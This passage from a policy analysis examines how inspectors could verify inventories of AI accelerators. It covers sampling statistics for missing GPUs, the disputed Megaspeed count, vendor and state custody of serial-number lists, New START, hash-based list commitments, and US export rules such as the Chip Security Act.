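If N = 100,000, D = 1,000 and β = 0.05, then the D-th root of β is 0.99701 and n is about 300. The table gives the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing unit.

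| Missing units that matter (D) | Units to check, list of 100,000 | Units to check, list of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 780 | 380 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 259,000 |

For β = 0.05, n ≈ 3N/D. If the missing units are 1% of the list, inspectors need about 300 readings whether the list has 100,000 entries or ten million. But D doesn't grow with the list, because a secret cluster of 780 H100s is equally dangerous whatever the size of the fleet it came from. Finding one of its chips by sampling the world's 20.2 million would take about 77,000 readings. Faster chips also increase the number of readings needed, because a cluster of the same computing power contains fewer of them. About 312 GB300s match the computing power of 780 H100s, and for D = 312 a list of 100,000 requires about 960 readings.

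A sample with no missing chips only puts an upper limit on how many are missing from the whole fleet. If inspectors check 300 GPUs from a fleet of 100,000 and find them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,000 are missing. Under the CNAS plan to check one exported chip in 2,000 each year, inspectors would sample only 50 from that fleet. If 1,000 were missing, the sample would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them. The plan would work much better against large-scale smuggling. If 25,000 chips were missing across all the exports it covered, each year's sample should include about 12 of them.

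Inspectors can also spread the work over several visits. A single visit with 300 readings has only a 26% chance of finding any of 100 missing GPUs, but 12 such visits, one a month, would have a 97% chance if the GPUs stay missing. Frequent visits can also find a gap sooner. 780 H100s would need only about a month for that run, so a yearly inspection may find the gap long after the run has ended. For the same reason, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon within one month.

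### When whole racks go missing

If inspectors selected 300 GPUs individually, they would have to visit about 270 racks. Reading all 72 GPUs in each of five racks would be far quicker and would give 360 readings.

That shortcut works if somebody has taken one GPU from each of 1,000 racks, because almost any five racks would include at least one with a gap. But if somebody has taken whole racks, the 1,000 missing GPUs would fill only 14 of the 1,389 racks, and five racks chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of including any of those 14.

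The formula still works if inspectors count racks instead of GPUs. With N = 1,389, D = 14 and β = 0.05, they have to visit about 267 racks. Software can list all the serial numbers in a rack, so inspectors might as well check every GPU in the racks they visit, about 19,200 in total. They would then also have a 95% chance of detecting the theft of just one GPU from each of 14 racks.

Sampling by building has the same problem. If a state declares 40 data centres and the missing racks all came from one of them, inspectors who visit four have a 10% chance of choosing the right one, however thoroughly they inspect each site. Drawing the sample from the national list avoids this, but it will send inspectors to nearly every large site.

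### Innocent mismatches

Real lists contain mistakes. If typing errors and late paperwork make 1% of the entries wrong, a sample of 300 at an honest site will turn up three mismatches on average, and the chance of finding none is about 5%. An agreement that defined every mismatch as a violation would therefore put almost every site in violation, including the honest ones.

Inspectors cannot simply tolerate a few mismatches either, because an operator with a flawless list and 1,000 missing GPUs would also produce about three. If the rule allowed up to six, an honest site with a 1% error rate would pass 97% of the time, but a site with the same error rate and another 1% of its GPUs missing would still pass 61% of the time. Inspectors therefore have to find out what caused each mismatch.

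| What inspectors find | What could resolve it | If nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| A different GPU in the slot | The vendor's repair record, showing both serial numbers | The listed GPU counts as missing |
| An empty slot | The operator produces that GPU elsewhere on site | It counts as missing |
| A unit "in repair" | The repairer confirms the serial number and the date it arrived | It counts as missing |
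| A unit "scrapped" | A witnessed destruction, or the vendor's receipt for the return | It counts as missing |
| A GPU that isn't on the list | A recent delivery or transfer that the seller confirms | Inspectors trace it and check more of the floor |
| A label and an electronic number that disagree | A repair record for the part | Inspectors seal the module and keep it for examination |

A short deadline, perhaps two days, makes it harder to fetch a GPU from abroad. The evidence should come from someone other than the operator wherever possible. If an operator could explain away 800 of its 1,000 missing GPUs with forged paperwork, only 200 would be left to find, and the chance that a sample of 300 includes one would drop from 95% to 45%.

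Suppose two of the three mismatches are explained by repairs, and the operator can't produce the third GPU. One missing GPU in a sample of 300 suggests about 333 missing in 100,000, but with so little evidence the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 1,800. Inspectors should therefore check a larger sample before anyone makes an accusation. An agreement should set the size of that second sample in advance, or the two sides will argue about it during the inspection.

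### Megaspeed

Officials and Nvidia staff have visited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, several times since 2024, but the published counts still don't agree. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Reporters who went to the address on the shipping records found a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign.

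| When | Who looked | At what | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A BIS official | A data centre in Johor, Malaysia | Hardware still in boxes |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and local law enforcement | A site in Singapore | None; the Justice Department then took over |
| By October 2025 | Nvidia staff, on several visits | Megaspeed's facilities | "No evidence of diversion" |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia staff | Data centres, then more warehouses | Accounts differ |
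| Announced November 2026 | An American law firm that Megaspeed hired | All its GPUs | A count still to come when announced |

The American officials worried about the boxes because a company can show inspectors packaged hardware and later ship it elsewhere. They suspected that some of Megaspeed's GPUs had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, three people familiar with the visit told the Times. According to a statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

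On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators why Nvidia had stopped shipments to Megaspeed, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Nvidia's teams had visited the Malaysian data centres and reported nothing to support the claims of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's general counsel halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

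Most of the methods described so far don't work on boxed GPUs, since a GPU in its packaging can't report a serial number or sign a challenge. Inspectors would have to draw boxes at random, open them and run a few modules in a test server. An agreement also needs a rule for when a party refuses an inspection. Nvidia could respond to a refusal only by stopping sales. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that an uncooperative party has something to hide, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation.

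#### The missing 50,000

The dispute over numbers starts with Megaspeed's imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. Bloomberg took the figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. Two accounts of Bloomberg's reporting describe a gap of 50,000 differently.

Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 GPUs, but failed to find the other 50,000. Stanciuc (2026) attributes the shortfall to Nvidia's paperwork in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, writing that Nvidia told American officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer GPUs through server makers and other partners than it actually had.

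In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. This could have been true if Nvidia's own list left out 50,000 GPUs that its partners had sold, because a list-to-floor test only looks for the GPUs on the list. If the list was complete and Nvidia's staff couldn't find 50,000 of the GPUs on it, the statement was wrong when Nvidia made it.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to the company. If the 136,000 includes these, a count that ended mid-month could easily have missed them. They would account for up to 35% of the 50,000. Comparing the count with a list frozen on a stated date would remove this uncertainty.

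Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many GPUs it found there. According to Grunewald, it now says it has identified "substantially" all of the GPUs, and Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy.

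None of this establishes that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company categorically denies it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) notes that authorities have not established an export-control violation. BIS did add Megaspeed to its Entity List from 23 November 2026, so sellers need a licence they will probably not get, but this is an administrative decision, not a court's verdict. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* cites a Reuters report that Malaysia is investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left for other countries. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate committee he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. Huang wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he "did not believe" Megaspeed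 in particular was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

A small sample would have been enough to detect a gap this large. If 50,000 of 136,000 GPUs were missing, eight serial numbers drawn at random from a complete list would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Megaspeed would then have had to produce that GPU or explain where it was. Investigators seem to have lacked a complete list of serial numbers and the right to open every box. The published figures are all totals, which both sides can dispute indefinitely by changing which warehouses they count.

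Checking electricity use might also have helped. American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Running 50,000 GPUs at roughly a kilowatt each takes about 50 megawatts, and a power company can confirm whether a site draws that much. Grunewald applies the same reasoning to the Thai firm OBON, the reported buyer in the Supermicro case. Its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. GPUs still in boxes use no power, though, so low electricity use could also mean that an honest company hasn't installed them yet.

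#### The announced census

Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

A census avoids the uncertainty of sampling. To have a 95% chance of noticing a single missing unit from a list of 100,000, inspectors would have to check 95,000, so they may as well check them all. But to find missing GPUs, the law firm would also have to compare the serial numbers of the units Megaspeed presents with lists from Nvidia, the server makers and any other sellers, including whoever supplied the GB300s in November 2025. If it published only a total near 136,000, readers would still not know whether these were the same GPUs that Megaspeed had imported.

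GPUs may also move while the firm is counting them. Reading serial numbers, rather than just counting boxes, would keep the firm from counting one GPU at two sites. But even a perfect count can't show where a GPU was the year before, so one that spent 2025 in Shanghai and then returned to Johor would count as present. GPUs can also leave after the count. Tom's Hardware mentions cases in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the GPUs onward. Seals on the racks and a second visit at an unpredictable date would make it riskier to remove GPUs after a count.

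### End-use checks and Nvidia's own visits

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. It does some before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. It does others, called post-shipment verifications, after delivery, to see whether the goods are where the buyer promised they would be. Export control officers at American embassies do many of the checks, and BIS also sends teams of agents from the United States.

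| | BIS end-use checks | Nvidia's post-shipment visits | Sampling under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | Roughly 1,000 to 1,500 a year in the early 2020s, for all controlled goods | No published total; "multiple" at Megaspeed | Fixed by the agreement |
| Who goes | Officials, with the host government's consent | The seller's staff, with the customer's consent | Inspectors whom both sides accept |
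| What they count | Usually the goods in one transaction | GPUs that Nvidia believes the customer has | A random sample from the whole list and the whole floor |
| What follows a refusal | Loss of licences, a listing, a criminal case | An end to sales | A violation, if the agreement makes it one |

The number of checks is a count of visits, most of which have nothing to do with AI chips, because BIS also controls aircraft parts, machine tools and laboratory equipment. An official who confirms that one shipment of 64 servers arrived learns nothing about the buyer's other shipments, so a check can be a good test of one transaction but add little to an inventory.

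Nvidia's staff know the hardware better than officials do, and Nvidia can compare serial numbers with its own shipment files. But they also have a customer relationship to protect, and they may enter only where the customer lets them. They usually report finding "no evidence of diversion", which doesn't show how many GPUs they looked for. To be useful for an inventory, a report would need to give the size of the list, the number of units sampled, how staff chose them, and how many they couldn't find.

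### Staff and cost

Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but so labour-intensive and costly that BIS should keep them for high-risk exports. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in 2027, more than twice what it had in 2025, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough. The money has to pay for licensing and enforcement across every controlled industry, and BIS has only about a dozen export control officers abroad.

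Sampling inspections would probably cost less than those figures suggest, although any estimate depends on guesses about working time. If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per rack, four pairs could cover 267 racks in about 11 hours. Pulling servers to read labels, sampling the floor and resolving mismatches might take the rest of the week, and preparing for the inspection and writing the report might take a second week. Each inspection would then take eight people two weeks, or 16 person-weeks. An inspectorate would need about 80 people, each spending 40 weeks a year on this work, to carry out 200 inspections a year, enough to visit 16 large sites every month. At $250,000 per person, including travel, they would cost $20 million, a little less than the price of 780 H100s at $30,000 each.

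The estimate leaves out the people who maintain the list and follow up leads, and it assumes that operators cooperate. An operator who disputes every request for access and every mismatch could easily double the time.

Cheaper methods could help decide where to send inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay measurements first, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks odd. In a video inspection, an auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera. The auditor doesn't have to travel, but the operator controls the building and the connection, and could stage the scene or generate a fake one with AI. A GPU's signed response to a challenge would be harder to fake than a picture of the GPU, but an H100 in a box couldn't provide one.

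Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS accredit private auditors, who could inspect many more sites than its own officers can. No such accreditation system exists yet.

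## Who keeps the list and why a rival would accept it

Every inspection of this kind starts from a list that somebody has to keep. If the United States and China both declared their accelerators, China would have to check the American declaration against files that mostly belong to American companies, and the United States would have to check some Chinese declarations against Huawei's files. Harack and colleagues call the state that must demonstrate compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. Here each state would be both. A Verifier needs cooperation to read a company's sales file, though it can use satellites without the Prover's permission.

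### The independence argument

The case for using vendors' records depends on three premises: companies made the records for business reasons before any agreement existed, several companies hold overlapping copies, and falsifying all the copies would be difficult. If all three are true, the records are independent evidence about a declaration, much as a bank's records are about a tax return.

The older records were not made to deceive treaty inspectors. A server maker that scanned eight modules into a server in March 2024 did so for warranty claims. But some buyers already had a reason to lie about who they were, because the United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. If prosecutors are right about Operation Gatekeeper, the sellers' files accurately recorded what the front buyers told them. Inspectors should therefore trust the serial numbers and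 dates in such files more than the names of end users.

Companies can also alter accurate records later. An administrator could delete the records of 780 H100s from a sales database with one command, and the same company owns the log of changes. A record's early date helps only if somebody can prove the record hasn't changed since.

A deletion is easier to notice when several companies hold copies of the same record. Nvidia could remove an H100 from its own files, but the contract assembler, server maker, distributor and operator might all still have the serial number. This helps less if one government can give orders to all of these companies. No government can do that for the H100, though Beijing may still see the companies as one camp, because many are in the United States or in Taiwan, which relies on American weapons. For an Ascend chip made entirely in China, the designer, foundry,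 server maker and most customers are Chinese, so the Chinese government could instruct them all.

The risk of being caught falsifying the records also depends on who keeps them. Suppose a cheat has to ask six organisations to change their files, and each request has a 10% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If all six answer to a government that jails leakers, and the chance per request falls to 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. The change wouldn't be noticeable in the chip company's accounts either. At $30,000 each, 780 H100s cost $23.4 million, less than 0.03% of sales for a company that sells $100 billion worth of chips a year.

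A state may not need to falsify these records at all, since it could leave them alone and report 780 working GPUs as scrapped.

A hostile vendor could also add false entries. If Nvidia's file showed 5,000 GPUs going to a Chinese state company that had never ordered them, China could not present the chips and would struggle to prove that they had never arrived. An agreement could guard against this by counting a sale only if the buyer or an independent carrier had confirmed the delivery.

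Defenders of vendor records can answer that a forger has to find every copy, because a Verifier could detect the forgery from a single one the forger missed. The GB300 rack apparently in Shanghai was discovered through a loan filing that neither Gigabyte nor its Malaysian customer controlled. Insurance policies, customs entries and a repairer's notebook can also preserve a serial number, and may turn up years later. Even a state that controls its vendors would risk being exposed by such records for as long as it kept the secret.

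Sceptics can reply that a government planning a secret training run would avoid leaving such copies. It would take chips straight from the factory for a military customer, pay from a classified budget and bind everyone involved to secrecy. No bank would lend against the chips and no independent shop would repair them. For this reason, China would worry about American intelligence agencies, and the United States would worry about the Chinese army.

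Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cheaters. Vendors' records are good evidence against smugglers, front companies and states that buy their chips abroad, because none of these has authority over the vendor. The records are poor evidence about the vendor's own government, so a rival would want factory counts and inspections in that country.

### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | Main advantage | Why a rival might object |
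|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Already has the files and understands them | It can edit them, it sells to the customers it reports on, and it answers to its home state |
| National agency | Can force every company in the country to report | It works for one of the parties |
| International body | Both sides help to choose its staff and rules | Its complete list would be a prize for spies |
| Escrow of committed lists | Nobody reveals a whole list | Comparing lists is harder, and a list can be false from the start |

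Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show why a rival might not trust a vendor to keep the list. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes deals between the two companies reportedly worth $12 billion. The deals don't show that anyone at Nvidia altered a record, but a rival would want more than Nvidia's word about a customer that large.

American regulators already limit how far they rely on vendors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Officials need the vendor's sales totals to check this. But a laboratory in the United States,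 not the vendor, has to test the chips, and it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. The laboratory has to meet conflict-of-interest rules and can't be under the control of a company based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Chinese government would hardly consider such a laboratory neutral, even though it is independent enough for the American government.

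A national agency has legal powers that a vendor lacks, but it may not have the data. In December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers and were struggling to enforce the new American rules.

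Bloomberg used Malaysian customs records to count Megaspeed's imports. But a customs record names the importer, which may be a subsidiary with a run-down shopfront, and it doesn't show who is using the chips a year later. The American senator Tom Cotton (2025) suggested sharing information with Malaysia and asked the Commerce Department to help Malaysian officials find out who really owned the country's new data-centre companies.

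An international body would be easier for both sides to accept. In nuclear safeguards, states send their accounting reports to the IAEA, which keeps the details confidential. A similar body for chips could combine vendors' files with national declarations and look for units that appear twice or not at all. But it would also hold the addresses of every military and intelligence data centre on the list. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff: the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. States have reason to worry about spies among the inspectors, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

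### The New START precedent

The United States and Russia kept track of each other's long-range missiles and bombers for years without a neutral custodian. New START, the nuclear arms treaty they signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each government gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier of letters and numbers and sent the identifiers to the other side. The two governments exchanged full data every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and its inspectors could read identifiers and compare them with the data.

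Each government listed its own weapons, and its rival accepted the list because the rival could check it. The rival also kept a copy, which made the list hard to change later. If a missile appeared at one base but its identifier was listed somewhere else, its owner had to explain why.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the only extension its terms allowed. Verification had already stopped by then. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. A list of accelerators would go out of date faster than a list of missiles. If owners replace 5% of their accelerators a year, after three years without updates about 14% of the entries would be for units that had been replaced.

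A chip registry would also be far larger than a missile list. In September 2022, the two countries together declared about 1,200 deployed missiles and bombers. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million accelerators, about 17,000 times as many. A clerk could investigate every discrepancy in a missile list by hand, but a chip registry would need software to separate repairs and typing errors from real gaps.

Governments own the missiles, but companies own most accelerators, so each state would need a law requiring these companies to report their stock and admit foreign inspectors. A missile also keeps its identity for life and has no second-hand market, while a technician can swap a GPU within minutes and its owner can sell it.

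The two governments also revealed less by exchanging lists than they would by exchanging lists of chips. Each side already knew roughly how many missile silos and bombers the other had from satellite images, which can't show how many GPUs are inside an intelligence agency's data centre. An agency might therefore refuse to hand over its list even if it would let inspectors check a few hundred entries.

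### Committing to a list without revealing it

A cryptographic hash function can make later changes to a list detectable while keeping the list secret. It turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and the only way to recover the text from the code is to guess it.

Take an operator with four GPUs. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

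| Entry | Serial number and location | Secret random value | Hash of the entry and its random value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001, Johor, rack 4 | 83127 | c41e |
| 2 | 1002, Johor, rack 4 | 50966 | 07b9 |
| 3 | 1003, Johor, rack 9 | 27740 | d25a |
| 4 | 1004, Johor, rack 9 | 91385 | 6f83 |

1. The operator hashes each entry together with its random value, which gives the codes in the last column.
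2. It hashes the codes in pairs. Suppose c41e and 07b9 give 9a60, while d25a and 6f83 give 3be7.
3. It hashes 9a60 and 3be7 together to get a single code, e81c. This is called the root. The operator publishes the root and the number of entries.
4. On the day of the inspection, a random draw picks entry 3. The operator reveals that entry and its random value, along with the codes 6f83 and 9a60.
5. The inspectors hash entry 3 and get d25a. They combine this with 6f83 to get 3be7, and combine that with 9a60 to get e81c.

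The result matches the published root, so entry 3 was on the list when the operator published the root. The inspectors can now go to rack 9 and read the GPU's serial number. They learn nothing about the other three GPUs except that the list has entries for them. For a list of 100,000, the operator would reveal 17 codes with each sampled entry, because every round of pairing halves the number of codes. A sample of 300 would disclose 0.3% of the list.

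If the operator later changed "rack 9" to "rack 12", entry 3 would have a different hash and would no longer lead to e81c. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find another entry that leads to e81c. The published root therefore lets inspectors detect any later edit if they sample the changed entry.

The root doesn't guarantee that the list was true or complete. An operator could leave out 780 GPUs or invent 780, and the root would look just as valid. Inspectors would still have to look for the sampled units and also check GPUs on the floor. They could point to any GPU and ask the operator to open its entry. If the operator couldn't, the GPU wasn't on the list.

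#### Why each entry needs a random value

Without the random values, outsiders could recover the serial numbers by guessing. If Nvidia's serial numbers do contain a week and a six-digit counter, one manufacturer has only about 52 million possible numbers for a given year. A good gaming GPU can compute more than 10 billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in less than a hundredth of a second. Trying every 13-digit number would take about 17 minutes. Adding the rack and site to the entry makes the guessing slower, but a spy agency may already have a list of likely sites.

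A properly chosen random value makes guessing impractical, because the number of possible values typically has 39 digits. Each entry needs its own value, because inspectors would learn a shared one when they opened the first entry and could then start guessing the rest.

#### Updates, comparisons and old files

Repairs and deliveries change the list constantly, so the operator would publish a new root every day or week and keep the old lists. For short-notice sampling, inspectors would draw from the list that matches the latest root the operator had published before the inspectors announced their visit.

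Committed lists make it harder to match records across lists, because finding a GPU that two operators both claim, or a sale that no buyer recorded, requires comparing whole lists. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets two parties find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. But it needs exact matches, so the parties would have to agree on a format for serial numbers before anyone committed to a list.

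Vendors could use the same method now, before any agreement. Nvidia and the server makers could each publish a root for their sales and repair files without naming any customers. If a treaty came in 2029, they could open the entries that inspectors asked for, and anyone could check that those entries hadn't changed since 2026. This would largely answer the objection that vendors can edit their records later, although it couldn't reveal changes made before the roots were published. The method is inexpensive and dates back to at least 1995, when an American company, Surety, began publishing hashes in the classified pages of the New York Times to prove that its customers' documents already existed.

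### The November 2026 remote-access rule

American law doesn't require anything like a committed list, but it has begun to demand more information about where exported chips are. An older rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security already made exporters of some high-performance computers file reports after shipment. A much broader rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that before this rule, American export controls did not stop a data centre from giving a customer remote access to chips that the customer couldn't legally import.

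A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. By coincidence, this is close to the 780 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's training limit in a month.

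The threshold applies to linked data centres taken together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading 800 H100s over eight connected sites. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers long after it bought the chips. Operators must therefore track who uses their GPUs as well as where the GPUs are. Those that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever later transfers the chips must make the report.

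The summary of the rule doesn't mention serial numbers, so the reports may give officials only totals. Supporters of a registry can argue for unit-level reports during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. Commerce also warns that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, which makes Malaysia's request for importers' names more urgent.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critique by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version's definition of a mechanism includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved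 destination. The bill permits physical inventories but doesn't require them, because the Commerce Department could choose another mechanism, such as location checks by software.

Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because owners can remove anything incriminating before the auditors arrive, unless inspections are random or come at very short notice. The bill would let Commerce make its audits unpredictable but wouldn't require it to.

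The committee also relaxed the timetable. Commerce would have a year after the bill became law to require the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the 2025 text. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive for four years. By then, chipmakers would have sold millions more chips.

Two less prominent provisions matter more for an inventory. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations, so a chip that stopped responding would have to be reported. Section 6(c) would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

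The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

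Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as practical, but Nvidia's later actions support his account. Within weeks of the interview, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The association represents companies with less advanced tools too, so its objection could be fair for some of them. The objection is much less convincing against on-site inventories, which need only serial numbers, a list and permission to enter. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before each one could connect.

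In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was still not law. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Even if the Act passes with the optional record intact, that record will cover only exported chips. The Commerce Department could therefore list GPUs in Johor and São Paulo, but not those in Virginia or Texas, which China would most want to count.
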